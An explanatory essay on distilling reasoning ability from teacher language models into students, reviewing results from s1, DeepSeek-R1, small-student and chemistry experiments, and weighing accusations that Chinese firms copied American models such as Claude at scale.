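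Both models started with weights already trained on an enormous amount of text, not from scratch, so the experiment compares two ways of finishing the training of a good model. It doesn't test a third way, training on human solutions to the same problems. *DeepSeek-R1* states that students of a good teacher consistently beat models trained on human data, but its table of distilled models compares them with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which differ from the students in much more than the source of their training answers.

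The amounts of compute used are also hard to compare. Each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained only by reinforcement learning, used 512 attempted solutions. At that rate, Qwen2.5-32B would have generated over five million solutions, more than six times the number of samples used to train the distilled model. But the teacher, a model with 671 billion parameters, also needed extensive reinforcement learning, so any saving depends on the teacher already existing, as in the Qwen3 experiment.

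A teacher may matter more for smaller students. In DeepSeek's early attempts, reinforcement learning failed to meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. After distillation on the 800,000 samples, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model finds itself, and a small model may almost never solve a hard problem.

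### How many traces a student needs

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a student of the same size on only 1,000 traces. Their baseline was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version of the model that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace and answer for each. They then removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they picked 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

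The next table compares this student, s1, with other models of the same size whose results Muennighoff and colleagues collected. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Teacher | Traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
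| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's student | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The baseline solved 8, s1 solved 15 and the Gemini teacher solved 18, so training on a thousand traces closed most of the gap between the baseline and the teacher. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, 47 times as many traces added only about nine percentage points. The returns from more traces clearly diminish, although these students also differ in how their makers chose and filtered the traces.

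The quality of the teacher seems to matter more than the number of traces. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B learned from equal numbers of traces, but the one with the stronger teacher scored 20 points higher on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues later made s1.1, a better version of their model that uses traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

The traces don't have to be correct. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 Gemini solutions were, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. A solution with one mistake near the end may still contain thousands of useful tokens. Keeping wrong image labels would make little sense, because a wrong class name contains no useful information.

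Choosing the questions carefully probably helped. A student trained on 1,000 random questions from the same collection solved 11 AIME problems, and one trained on all 59,000 solved 16. But the selection relied partly on the length of the traces, so the teacher had to write all 59,029 of them first. A laboratory paying for each answer would therefore save almost no money by training on only 1,000, though training would take 7 processor-hours instead of the 394 needed for the full set.

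Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples are enough because the pre-training data already contained a great deal of reasoning, and fine-tuning merely activates an ability the model already has. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion, but from the same model, so it isn't independent support. The small benefit from 58,000 further traces fits this explanation. If it is right, the result can't be extended to a student with random weights, which would have no such ability to activate. The main comparisons also lack a student trained on human solutions to the 1,000 questions, so part of the gain might not need a teacher.

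### Small students and long traces

Small models may have trouble learning from long traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces with a lot of checking and backtracking, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size, wrote short solutions. A second experiment compared solutions from the 72-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests, in percent.

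| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Long traces help larger students and hurt smaller ones, and the effect reverses somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The same happened with four Llama students from Meta. Teacher size has a similar but weaker effect, which resembles the capacity gap in image networks.

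The differences near the crossover are small. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so solving one more problem on either can raise the average by half a point or more. The 3-billion-parameter student lost 3.1 points from long traces, and two AIME problems account for 1.3 of those points. The trend across ten students is much more convincing than any one comparison.

Mixing the two kinds of solution worked better than using either alone. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9% when one fifth of its examples had long traces and the rest had short ones. A mixture of solutions from the large and small teachers gave 45.8%. Mixing is easy for a laboratory to try because it needs no new method.

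However, size may not be the real limit. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 56.2% on the MATH test after training on 7,500 long traces. DeepSeek's student with half as many parameters scored 83.9% on 500 problems from the same collection, after training on over a hundred times as many samples. That student started from a model specialized in mathematics, and Li and colleagues found that such models have much less trouble with long traces. Li and colleagues also stopped every answer at 16,000 tokens, which may have cut off answers from students that had learned to write at length. A small student with enough traces and suitable pre-training can evidently learn a lot from a strong reasoner, but a few thousand long traces may hurt a general-purpose student more than they help.

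### Style and ability

In 2023, many people thought that copying a language model from its text didn't work. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the imitations, which were fluent, confident and well organized. But fine-tuning brought the models little closer to ChatGPT on tests of ability, except on the kinds of tasks that the training answers covered thoroughly. The models had copied ChatGPT's style much better than its content. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that closing the gap by imitation would take an impractical amount of data, and that developers should build better base models instead.

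The results from 2025 show that text can transfer ability. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a confident style cannot raise the score, yet s1 improved from 8 solved problems to 15. Unlike in earlier imitation work, the teachers wrote out their reasoning, the students had much stronger pre-training, and the training questions closely matched the tests. The last two differences fit the findings of Gudibande and colleagues, who saw gains where the imitation data covered the task and recommended better base models. Their pessimism about broad imitation may still be justified, because s1 and DeepSeek's students were mostly tested on mathematics, science and programming.

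Style also proved harder to separate from ability. Li and colleagues found that the tokens whose ranking changed most after training on traces were mainly expressions such as "wait" and "but", which often come before the model checks its work in a reasoning trace. Muennighoff and colleagues used this by adding "Wait" whenever s1 was about to stop, which made it continue reasoning. With this change, s1 solved 17 AIME problems instead of 15. The difference is too small to be sure of, but it suggests that a verbal habit can lead a model to use abilities it already has.

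### More traces in a specialist field

The diminishing returns in mathematics may not apply to subjects the student knows less well. In September 2026, Tu and colleagues tested this on 14 kinds of chemistry task, such as describing and generating molecules. Their student, Qwen3-8B, scored only 19.3 on these tasks before training.

The teacher was another copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on chemistry questions and their correct answers, without reasoning. Tu and colleagues then had it write reasoning traces and kept the complete ones that ended in the correct answer. This left 360,000 examples from a collection of about three million questions. They trained students on subsets ranging from 50,000 examples to the full set, and report that the chemistry score rose from 19.3 to 32.5. The untrained student also scored 19.3, so that figure is probably the starting point rather than the result with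 50,000 examples. If so, the gain from 50,000 to 360,000 examples was smaller than 13 points, but the score was still rising at 360,000. Performance on other chemistry tests hardly changed, and performance in other subjects fell slightly.

Mathematics traces may activate knowledge the student already has, while in chemistry it has to learn the details of molecules from the examples. This would explain why 360,000 traces still helped in chemistry when 59,000 were hardly better than 1,000 in mathematics.

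The experiment also allows a rare comparison between distillation and training on labels, because the teacher is the label-trained model and has the same size and starting weights as the student. Tu and colleagues made several teachers, adjusting all the weights in one and only selected layers in another, which keeps a model closer to its original behaviour. The students in this table all learned from the same number of traces.

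| Model | The 14 chemistry tasks | Other chemistry tests | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Trained on its own traces | 21.1 | 59.3 | 42.0 |
| Teacher, all weights trained on labels | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Student of that teacher | 40.6 | 46.1 | 25.2 |
| Teacher, selected layers trained on labels | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Student of that teacher | 29.5 | 60.5 | 42.1 |

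Distillation has no clear advantage here. The first teacher beats its student in every column, by 19 points on the chemistry tasks, and the second is about as good as its student. Someone with all these labels could train on them directly and skip the traces. The second student overtook its teacher when trained on all 360,000 examples, probably because filtering against the correct answers had removed many of the teacher's mistakes.

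Only 9% of the first teacher's traces were complete, and those averaged 233 words, compared with 2,476 for the original model. Training on answers alone had taught this teacher to skip most of the reasoning. The second teacher completed 92.5% of its traces, at nearly the original length. A laboratory should therefore read some of a teacher's traces as well as check its score.

Training a student on explanations written to fit a known answer can be worse than training it without explanations. Tu and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-8B the correct answers, had it write reasoning that led to them, and trained a student on the result. On translation into and out of eight less common languages, the student's score fell from 29.5 to 6.0.

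A teacher from a different developer also improved the student. Intern-S1-mini, a science model built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model, scored 34.8 on the chemistry tasks without further training. Training on its traces raised Qwen3-8B's score from 19.3 to 31.3. This result is only weak evidence about copying an unrelated model, because both teacher and student come from Qwen3. Tu and colleagues still used correct answers to choose the traces.

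### How much commercial copying matters

In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly targeted reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. Some requests had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, so the companies wanted more than text to imitate.

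US authorities have since made similar accusations. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. The agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" but accuse Chinese companies of using it maliciously and "at an industrial scale".

Much of this copying is done openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, which AsiaOne published in November 2026. In one 2024 paper from that set, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build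 competitors.

People disagree about how much the copying helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three are anonymous, and both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, which also has an interest because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips, writes that their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security, a site about law and national security, says engineering alone clearly didn't produce China's gains in efficiency. Its evidence is reports of how much the companies copied, which don't show how much the copying helped.

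The best evidence would come from comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the copied answers and one without. Anthropic's report does not include this comparison, and Anthropic could hardly make it, because it lacks the companies' training data and unfinished models.

The number of exchanges allows a rough estimate of how much the copied text could have contributed. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, all 16 million would come to 80 billion. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 185 times as many. The copied text can't have supplied most of such a model's general knowledge, but it could have taught particular skills, since 17,000 traces were enough for a large gain in mathematics. By that standard, even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a substantial transfer set. However, the trace experiments tested short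 problems with checkable answers, while most of the exchanges were aimed at long programming tasks, where the gains could be quite different.

Strong reasoning is also possible without copied traces. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3's base model using only reinforcement learning, which raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model may still have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used in pre-training included many answers written by those models, though it denies that DeepSeek added any on purpose.

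To rule out copying from a reasoning model, DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After this training, the Qwen model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version. A model can therefore learn to reason better without traces from a reasoning model, but DeepSeek's distilled student of the same size scored much higher, at 55.5%.

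The doubts about copying from text alone are partly justified. A service that hides its probabilities makes each answer less informative, and Gudibande and colleagues were right that imitation can't replace a good base model. But the students in the 2025 experiments also learned from text alone, and a company with a strong base model needs surprisingly few traces to improve a particular skill. Anthropic is developing safeguards to make its answers less useful for distillation, but Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences that seem effective right after distillation stop working once the student is trained further.

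This evidence better supports calling copying "one factor among several" than "the main reason". Copying can save a developer much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, but the developer still has to supply the pre-trained model, which contributes most of the knowledge and, if Muennighoff and colleagues are right, much of the reasoning ability. The official could still be right about certain skills or companies. Only the developers could run the comparison needed to settle the question, and they have little reason to publish the result.
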